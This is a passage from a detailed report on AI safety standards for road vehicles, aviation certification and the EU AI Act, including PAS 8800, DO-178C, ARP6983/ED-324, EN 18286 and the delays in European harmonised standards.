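The study works better as an example of the method than as proof that this network is safe. The network's training data came from six discharge cycles and included no charging, even though the worst hazard occurs during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results carry over, but anyone doing a completeness check under PAS 8800 should question that. They also left tests of the monitor itself to later work.

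### Who sets the targets?

Battery charge is fairly easy to specify because engineers know which temperatures and voltages are dangerous, but automated driving is much harder. Werling and colleagues object that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned an acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. They argue that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives developers a way to do this at level 3 and above. A team could therefore follow PAS 8800 carefully and show only that its pedestrian detector meets an unjustified target.

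Their proposal, the Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving, comes from the development of BMW's first level 3 system. It measures the parts separately and calculates the risk of the whole car from the results. Measuring the finished car's crash rate instead would in principle remove the need for component targets, but it runs into the problem of failure-free hours described earlier for IEC 61508.

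Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. A sensor with no misses may still fail one day, so the framework's statistical method estimates the failure probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss. If they fail independently, the probability is

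p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 91,000 encounters. Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as the 1,000 encounters used here.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray blinded two of them at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail to brake about once in 9,000 encounters, ten times as often as calculated. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no case of both being blinded. The framework includes a separate analysis of failures that occur together. It then estimates the overall risk by simulating dangerous situations many times, varying the sensors' errors and the behaviour of other road users. The simulations also show which components contribute most to the risk, so developers know where to improve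 the design if the risk is too high.

This is a credible way to derive targets, and it helped BMW obtain approval. But BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare and the car can usually stop quickly. Nobody has shown in comparable public detail that the method works for a taxi in a busy city. The method also leaves open how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political question.

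### Drafts, regulations and revisions

In March 2023, Simkin expected PAS 8800 by March 2024 and TS 5083 by the end of 2023 (*AI and Functional Safety*, 2023). The first came out about nine months later than expected and the second about 16 months later. Firms could have started from drafts, since a reseller offered a draft of PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, before the final version appeared. BMW may have done so, because Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind its level 3 system as building on PAS 8800, and that system reached customers in 2024, months before the standard came out. They do not say when BMW began using PAS 8800, so this at most suggests that it worked from a draft.

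ISO's TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring a complete driving system at level 3 or 4, and an annex applies PAS 8800 to the system's AI components. However, it exempts any system in use or under development before publication, including every driverless taxi on the road in April 2025. It also does not cover safety during development, so a test car like Uber's would still fall outside it.

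Regulators have used provisional documents before. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the people who assess these systems to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the PAS version of ISO 21448. The PAS therefore had a role in law more than a year before the full standard existed. More recent proposals focus on the manufacturer's safety case. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review the safety case, and the global regulation that UN negotiators drafted for a vote in June 2026 would require manufacturers to submit one. Manufacturers could use PAS 8800 to help write the part about AI, but they would not have to.

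The length of the lag depends on which document is used to measure it. UL 4600 came out two years after the Tempe crash and six months before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, in October 2020. PAS 8800, the first of the five documents to focus on AI, came out nearly seven years after the crash and four years after Waymo's launch. Both lags are longer if measured from the earlier use of learned perception in test cars and driver assistance systems.

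Progress towards firmer requirements has been uneven. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, but its catalogue lists two planned successor parts as abandoned. One of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was to contain general requirements. In June 2026 the same working group instead began two Technical Reports, which cannot contain requirements. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* will provide examples, and its *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* may help with the missing targets. Under ISO's rules, the committee has until December 2030 to turn PAS 8800 into another kind of document or let it lapse.

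## Aircraft: no certificate until the method of proof exists

Aircraft makers must prove to a regulator that their designs are safe before an airline can carry passengers in them. Uber faced no such federal requirement before testing its driving software on the streets of Tempe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify an aircraft design, including its software, only after accepting a *means of compliance*, which is a way of showing that the design meets the safety rules. A missing standard therefore delays the aircraft, whereas in factories and on roads, products can be used without the protection a standard would provide.

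### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

RTCA, an American non-profit that writes aviation standards, published its first guidance on aircraft software, DO-178, in 1982. The Boeing 767 entered service with digital flight displays the same year. Airliners had carried digital navigation computers since about 1970, so the guidance came about 12 years after first use, but still 16 years before IEC 61508. RTCA revised it in 1985 and 1992, and issued the current edition, DO-178C, in December 2011. Suppliers may propose another method, but nearly all follow DO-178C because both the American and European regulators accept it.

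Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed, and give it a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every outcome of every decision |
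| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No set amount |
| E | None | None | DO-178C does not apply |

The limits in the third column apply to the system as a whole. Like IEC 61508, DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself but specifies how developers must work. At levels A to C, they write requirements in increasing detail until a programmer can code from them. They also record which requirement each piece of code serves, because code without a requirement might do something nobody asked for. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

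Neither check works on a neural network. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, gives the example of a network with thousands of weights that perform basic arithmetic. An engineer can require the network to recognise a runway, but no particular weight implements that requirement. Measuring how much of the code has been tested doesn't help either, because the network runs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. Testing the network on one clear photograph would satisfy the measure but reveal almost nothing about how it performs in fog.

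The problem is much smaller at level D, where DO-178C does not call for detailed requirements behind the code or a set amount of coverage. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that a low-criticality learned system could meet every objective of the existing standards if its developers organised their work in a certain way. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) makes the same case at level C for a system that reads airport signs with two dissimilar networks, each a safeguard against the other's errors. There is no accepted solution for levels A and B.

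### The ARP6983/ED-324 project

In 2019 the engineering society SAE and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, formed a joint group (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114) to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. Its members come from industry, universities and regulators. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group was to begin with a report on gaps in existing standards, due within six months. That report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, came out in April 2021.

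The standard itself will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, and its expected date has kept moving.

| Date of forecast | Expected publication |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| December 2024 | 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| Early December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which already applied the draft to a detection system, gives the first forecast. EUROCAE (2024) quotes an SAE director giving the second. The latest date may be a placeholder, since EUROCAE gives the same one for two other unfinished documents. The target slipped by about 18 months in the 30 months after June 2024. Even if the group meets the latest date, the work will have taken about seven years, roughly twice what ISO normally allows.

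Disagreement seems to account for much of the delay. The group was still resolving conflicting views at its 24th plenary meeting in December 2023 (SAE Update, 2024). In SAE's first ballot on the draft, which closed in April 2025, voters sent in about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

The draft adds a layer between the whole system and its individual software and hardware items. Engineers group the learned model with the code that prepares its inputs and outputs into one unit with its own requirements. They specify and check the data, train the model and test it against those requirements. After testing, they convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, using DO-178C or its hardware equivalent, and check that the converted version still behaves like the trained one. The code on the aircraft traces back to the trained model, and evidence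 about data and performance has to connect that model to what the engineers wanted.

The first edition will cover crewed aircraft, drones and air traffic systems, but only models that are trained on labelled examples and frozen before use, so they cannot learn in flight. It will also exclude cybersecurity and human factors, and leave reinforcement learning to a second edition. The standard cannot be used for aircraft functions above level C. These limits would exclude NASA's self-adapting F-15 controller because it learns in flight and its function is too critical.

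The level C ceiling also excludes some promising uses. According to the FAA, developers of the newest collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, used machine learning to produce the risk models that replaced its predecessor's hand-designed logic. The aircraft carries the result as a large table of numbers, and ordinary software reads values from it. In 2016, Stanford researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table for the drone version, which reduced the storage needed from about two gigabytes to a few megabytes. But collision-avoidance software on airliners is normally level B, so the new standard would not cover a network that did this job there.

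### A dispute about process

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants the draft in time to support new European rules, while the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model. The FAA would rather see evidence about the finished model on the aircraft.

The FAA's position is reasonable, since a team can document its data and training thoroughly and still produce a poor model. But testing the finished product would require an impractical number of failure-free hours, as it does under IEC 61508. Level A would take about 3 billion. Direct measurement works best where developers can easily generate test cases and know the right answer to each, as they could in one of the FAA's first machine-learning projects.

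### A neural network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, makes a function that recommends the most efficient altitude for a flight. The usual algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do the job. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore its advice.

Collins took the network to the FAA through an *issue paper*, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle something existing guidance does not cover. The company described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The two sides agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The approval establishes how Collins may prove that the network is safe, but does not certify a product. Darren Cofer, who co-wrote the published account with two others, works for Collins.

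The FAA has told industry which properties of a finished model it wants developers to measure. For a network of this kind, the evidence might look like this:

- **Precision and expected error.** The team compares the network's altitudes with those from the original algorithm, and estimates how far apart they will be in service.
- **Confidence.** It states how sure it is of that estimate, given the number of cases it has tested.
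- **Sensitivity.** It changes the inputs slightly. An extra 100 kilograms of fuel should not move the recommendation by thousands of feet.
- **Data completeness.** It checks that the data cover every weight, temperature and wind the aircraft may meet.
- **Behaviour outside those limits.** It feeds the network impossible or unfamiliar inputs and makes sure the pilot does not receive a confident but meaningless altitude.

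This is manageable because the original algorithm can supply the right answer for any case. If the network had five inputs and the team tried 20 values of each, a computer could check all 3.2 million combinations. The team would still need the sensitivity tests to rule out strange behaviour between those values.

A camera that helps a pilot find the runway is far harder to test. No algorithm can supply the right answer for every image, so people have to label them. There are more possible black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels than atoms in the observable universe, and engineers cannot list every combination of glare, snow and worn paint. The Collins project shows that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing rules, but it offers little guidance on how to approve one that interprets camera images.

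### What EASA and the FAA allow so far

EASA began with general guidance and is turning it into rules. It sorts AI by how much authority a person keeps. At level 1, the system helps someone who makes the decisions and carries them out. At level 2, it may act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. At level 3, it acts with remote supervision or none. These levels are separate from the DALs, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

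In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA covered levels 1 and 2 and said it would at first accept no learned components at DAL A or B. It limits components that learn from unlabelled data to DAL D or below. EASA also does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of items within a learned component, which could rule out safety arguments that rely on one network to compensate for another. For air traffic software, EASA's ceiling is lower than the one in the draft ARP6983/ED-324, so EASA could refuse to consider a product even if its supplier followed the new standard.

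EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also issued a draft concept paper that extends to reinforcement learning and level 3.

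EASA can set special conditions for an individual project, so applicants do not have to wait for all this. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. But EASA's (2026) summary of its work for Asian and Pacific regulators, given in September 2026, listed guidance, proposed rules and research, and no approved system. It described near-term uses including assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis.

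The FAA started from individual projects such as the Collins network. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they require only that equipment does its job and that failures cause no unacceptable hazard. But the agency lacks an accepted way to show that a model meets these requirements. In its 2024 roadmap, it encourages companies to begin with low-criticality functions, experimental aircraft and small drones. It planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. The FAA thought that methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible between 2027 and 2029, and treated systems that learn in service as a research subject. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still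 recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

If the two agencies set different requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same product twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make some learned systems too expensive to sell.

### What waiting costs

Learned systems could help helicopter crews find casualties in bad weather, spot unexpected obstacles and detect failing parts earlier. Bezzecchi and colleagues list these benefits but do not estimate how many accidents the delay allows. All three authors work for manufacturers that would like to sell such systems, but the benefits could still be real.

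The case for waiting is strong for airliners. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. A new system could worsen that record far more than it could improve it. The case is weaker for small aircraft. American general aviation, which includes most private flying, has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, on the order of a hundred times the airlines' rate. A learned system that makes occasional errors might still save lives there, so the FAA's plan to accept more risk outside scheduled passenger service makes sense as more than a way to gain experience.

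Certification before use does not guarantee safety either. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after conventional flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but Boeing had underestimated the danger of a failure, and the FAA had certified the aircraft. Engineers can use DO-178C effectively to find code that departs from its requirements, but other engineers have to get those requirements right.

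Waiting for a method of proof also slows the research that could produce one. EASA excludes DAL A and B partly because operating experience is limited, but the exclusion keeps developers from gaining experience with those functions in airline service. Years of experience with systems that recommend altitudes will not show how often a camera mistakes a taxiway for a runway. Developers could measure this by flying the camera on ordinary airline flights, with no connection to the controls or the pilots' displays, and comparing its output with where the aircraft landed. The installation would still need approval, but engineers would only have to show that it could not interfere with anything else on board.

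## The EU AI Act: a law that waited for its standards

The EU AI Act set deadlines before the standards for meeting them were ready, whereas aviation regulators withhold a certificate until someone can prove that an aircraft is safe. The Act, published in July 2024, gave companies until August 2026 or August 2027 to meet its duties for high-risk AI systems. Legislators counted on the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to explain by then how to meet those duties. The standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months.

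The Act can classify a system as high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. Annex III lists the uses, such as hiring and safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those on lifts, medical devices and pressure equipment such as steam boilers. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery have their own rules.

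### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, EU legislators have usually written only the "essential requirements" for a product and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act's requirements are very broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act gives no figure for either. A company that wants to sell a learned model that detects ruptures in a gas network and closes valves cannot tell from the Act how many ruptures the model may miss.

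After the standards bodies approve a harmonised standard, the European Commission checks it against the law before citing it in the Official Journal. Following a cited standard creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that suspects a violation has to disprove conformity. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption covers only those requirements.

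Companies may prove compliance without harmonised standards, but this is usually more complex and expensive. Several product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, they keep this option only if they also follow harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for the system. Otherwise they have to use a notified body, which costs more.

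The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. The table shows what each might have to settle for the gas-network model.

| Area | A question for the company | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Which failures must it consider, and how much risk may remain? | Draft |
| Data | Must the training data include rare events, such as a rupture during an earthquake? | Draft |
| Record keeping | Which readings and decisions must the system store? | Draft |
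| Information for users | What must the network's operators know about its limits? | Draft |
| Human oversight | When must an operator be able to overrule it? | Draft |
| Accuracy | How should the company measure missed ruptures and false alarms? | Draft |
| Robustness | What should happen if a pressure sensor fails? | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | How must it resist someone who feeds it false readings? | Draft |
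| Quality management | Who approves a design change, and who investigates an accident? | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | How should an assessor examine the evidence? | Draft |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists every standard except quality management as still in development. This apparently remained true in early December.

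### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends the request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
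| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard under the Act |

The original deadline was probably unrealistic. The committee had 23 months to write standards in ten areas, while ISO allows 36 months to bring one ordinary standard to its final draft. The Commission also sent the request before legislators had agreed on the Act, so the experts had about nine months between the Act's publication and the deadline. The June 2025 amendment extended the deadline by four months, two of which had already passed. CEN and CENELEC then expected to adopt the standards in 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee's work closely.

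EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the first request to its citation, including three months between approval and citation. That is not especially slow, since the longest ordinary ISO project takes about 44 months. The standard was therefore late as much because of the timetable in the law as because of the committee's speed.

### How the 2026 regulation moved the dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. Its preamble attributes the postponement to both late standards and delays in setting up national authorities to enforce the Act, so the rules might have been postponed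 even if the standards had been finished on time.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the rules 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the dates above. The final regulation instead starts the rules on those dates. This makes it easier for companies to plan, and nobody on the committee can bring the rules forward or delay them by working faster or slower. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to meet the duties without them unless the EU postpones the rules again.

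EN 18286 came about ten weeks after it was legally needed under the original timetable, but more than 13 months before it is needed under the new one. The other standards could still be on time if they appear during 2027.

The postponement may have a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts systems that are on the market before the rules apply. The 2026 regulation clarifies that the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its first rupture detector in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that model to private network operators for years without meeting the high-risk rules. A significant design change would end the exemption. The preamble does not explain whether retraining counts as one, so a manufacturer might put off a useful safety improvement rather than risk losing the exemption.

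The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI controller that adjusts a boiler's fuel supply to save gas would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules only if a wrong setting could not hurt anyone. This test resembles the distinction between usage levels C and D in TR 5469, and manufacturers will probably argue about it in the same cases, where a conventional trip would prevent an accident if the AI failed.

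The Commission must now request further standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the laws that cover their products. These new standards will build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which do not yet exist.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a wider set of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published a Commission decision citing it.

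A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control its work. For the gas-network model, the company would have to decide who sets the accuracy target, how engineers test the model, who approves a new version and how customers report failures. The standard covers an AI system from design through use to retirement. According to the AI governance firm Lumenova AI (2025), which has since updated its page, a company that already has a quality system for its own industry can extend it instead of starting again.

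However, the company could follow all these procedures and still choose a poor target. An auditor could confirm that engineers had tested the model and recorded the results, whether it missed one rupture in ten or one in 10,000. The other standards deal with accuracy and robustness, but even they may specify how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum for each use.

EN 18286 also has a narrow legal effect. According to Lumenova AI, the standard supports Article 17(1), on quality management, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. It does not cover the Act's main requirements for the system itself, so a manufacturer cannot use it alone to avoid assessment by a notified body under the product laws described above.

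### Why the committee could not adopt ISO and IEC texts

European committees often adopt international standards unchanged, and the Commission prefers to rely on them where they fit the law. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, was an obvious candidate for JTC 21 to use for quality management. But in May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, indicated that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

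The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two texts differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in the purpose of the management system. In ISO's management-system standards, risk is broadly the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A rupture that could injure a family would be a serious risk under the Act even if the company was insured well enough to lose little money. Companies can choose to include public safety among their objectives under the ISO approach, but the Act requires them to account for it.

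The AI Office's warning came 11 months before the original deadline, so the committee had little time to write a European replacement. On other subjects, the committee had less international work to draw on, and Smith notes that the Act contains requirements that no existing international standards project covers.

### Why insiders think the work is late

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* attributes much of the delay to the size of the committee, JTC 21. It has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and Smith describes its structure as the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen. More people bring more objections to resolve. Smith also points to the standards bodies' limited resources and the complexity of writing several connected standards at once. The shortage of experts is especially difficult because ISO and IEC projects covering the same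 subjects may need the same specialists.

Another cause is that the Commission asked for standards on matters where no settled practice exists. JTC 21 finished the quality management standard first, which gives this explanation some support because companies have used quality systems for decades. The drafts on accuracy and robustness are taking longer, although they come from the same large committee, working under the same rules and with the same shortage of experts. The committee's size alone therefore does not explain the difference. Still, one early success is weak evidence, since the committee may simply have given that draft priority.

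A Commission review in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, suggests what the experts are struggling with. About a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission expects a harmonised standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product complies.

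That is much stricter than the car industry's own standard, ISO/PAS 8800, which lets each developer argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A European committee cannot easily allow this, because authorities have to presume that anyone who follows its standard complies with the law. If each company could choose its own target, one with a lax target could claim the same legal protection as a careful one.

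### Medical devices, radio equipment and cement

Other EU laws have had to wait for standards. The current medical devices regulation dates from 2017, and the certification company DQS reported that the Commission was still adding and updating references to harmonised standards in June 2026, including those for transfusion equipment and protection against sharp instruments. In the meantime, manufacturers have relied on standards that represent the state of the art but carry no presumption of conformity.

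The closest precedent is the EU's cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment. They were due to apply from August 2024, but the EU postponed them by a year because the standards were not ready. Smith writes that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body until the Commission cited the EN 18031 series in 2025.

Cement is the most revealing comparison because its chemistry is old and well understood, yet the revision of EN 197-1, the main European cement standard, has taken more than a decade. Cybersecurity standards under the newer Cyber Resilience Act are also late. In July 2026 the Commission drafted a two-month extension of their deadlines, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

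AI cannot have caused these delays. They all involved a legal review before citation. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission has since tightened its checks. It acknowledges that when it relied on outside consultants, problems found only at the end commonly led to rejections or further revisions. To avoid this with AI standards, it is sending officials to JTC 21's meetings and reviewing drafts early. But Smith's examples are all late standards, so they don't show how often the European system delivers on time, or how much of JTC 21's delay would have happened anyway.

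### The acceleration package

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
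- If a draft passed the public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone may comment, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. The committee would deal with the comments in the next edition.

EN 18286 gives an idea of the time this could save. According to iTeh's catalogue, its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026 and its formal vote closed on 11 June, so revising the text and voting on it again took 20 weeks.

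The measures caused heated arguments within the committee over working methods, participation and governance. Opponents mainly object that the measures break with consensus, the principle that gives these standards much of their authority. A few people now write the text, and the rest see it late. More seriously, if a national body points out during the enquiry that a robustness test is flawed, the committee may publish the flawed test anyway and correct it in a later edition. ISO allows this shortcut only when the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

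CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary and that every draft still goes to the working groups and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. They made the decision in consultation with the bodies that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. Their reply is a fair answer to the complaint about exclusion, since national bodies can still vote down a bad draft, but it is less convincing on the unresolved comments. A national body that finds one flaw in an otherwise useful draft must either reject the whole standard or accept the flaw until the next edition. The Commission could refuse to cite a seriously flawed text, but that would cause more delay.

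The package had not clearly worked by autumn 2026. EN 18286 was already about to enter its enquiry when the boards met, and it went through the ordinary formal vote. None of the six delayed drafts had become a harmonised standard by 21 October, ten weeks before the end of the target quarter.

### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. But in a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched two months later, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

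These figures may conflict less than they seem. The campaign group grouped consultants with companies, but some consultants may have called themselves independent in the questionnaire. The two counts may also have covered different people, since membership changes and not everyone answers a questionnaire. Neither count shows who writes the text or whose objections prevail.

Small firms and civil society do have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group and publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on the work to outsiders. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according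 to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU helps pay for this, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions. But those sums cover their standards work in every field, and most large technology companies could spend far more on AI alone.

The Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but the companies that know most about AI systems also have an interest in how strict the standards are. Outsiders should therefore be able to check who argued for what, but at present they cannot. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about each other's identity or affiliation.

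In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was not making the process open or accountable enough. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has legal effect only after citation, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. But the judges did not decide whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman noted in April 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

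On 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews their work meaningfully before approving it. Anjinho still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, but cannot force it to act on them. The Ombudsman's office announced the suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

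More openness might slow the committee down if it made experts more guarded, but it would also help outsiders understand the delay. Without public minutes, they have to rely on participants' accounts of whether the cause is a scientific problem, a commercial dispute or a shortage of time.

### A code instead of standards for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It points developers instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce severe risks.

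Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code in about ten months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. They published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. They worked much faster than JTC 21 partly because they did not need approval from national standards bodies, so the chairs could hear objections and then settle the text themselves.

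The code was produced faster than the standards, but it gives developers weaker legal protection. Developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show how they comply, but the 2026 regulation confirms that it gives no presumption of conformity. If the Commission doubts that a developer has met its duties, it does not have to start by assuming that following the code was enough. The code also leaves developers considerable freedom over how to measure a model's risks and how much risk to accept, so the experts did not have to settle the kind of question that is holding up the standards on accuracy and robustness.

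## ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards adopted before any law requires them

Companies sometimes follow a standard before any law requires it, often because their customers ask for it. The leading example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, seven months before the EU published the AI Act. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work, whether it makes chatbots or factory robots. Early adoption could help committees write better standards for industrial AI, but studies of similar schemes suggest adoption changes companies' behaviour mainly when outsiders check on them.

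### What the standard requires

An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Managers write an AI policy and decide who is responsible for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks of each AI system, including its possible effects on people outside the organisation, and choose how to deal with those risks. The organisation also has to audit its own work and correct any problems it finds.

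An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data governance, bias and suppliers, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The organisation must consider all of them and justify leaving any out. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company that already uses either can extend its procedures to AI.

The company has to set criteria for how much risk it will accept, but the standard gives no limit. It also contains no test for any particular kind of AI system.

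### How certification works

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without telling anyone. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, whose auditors first read the company's policies and risk assessments. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

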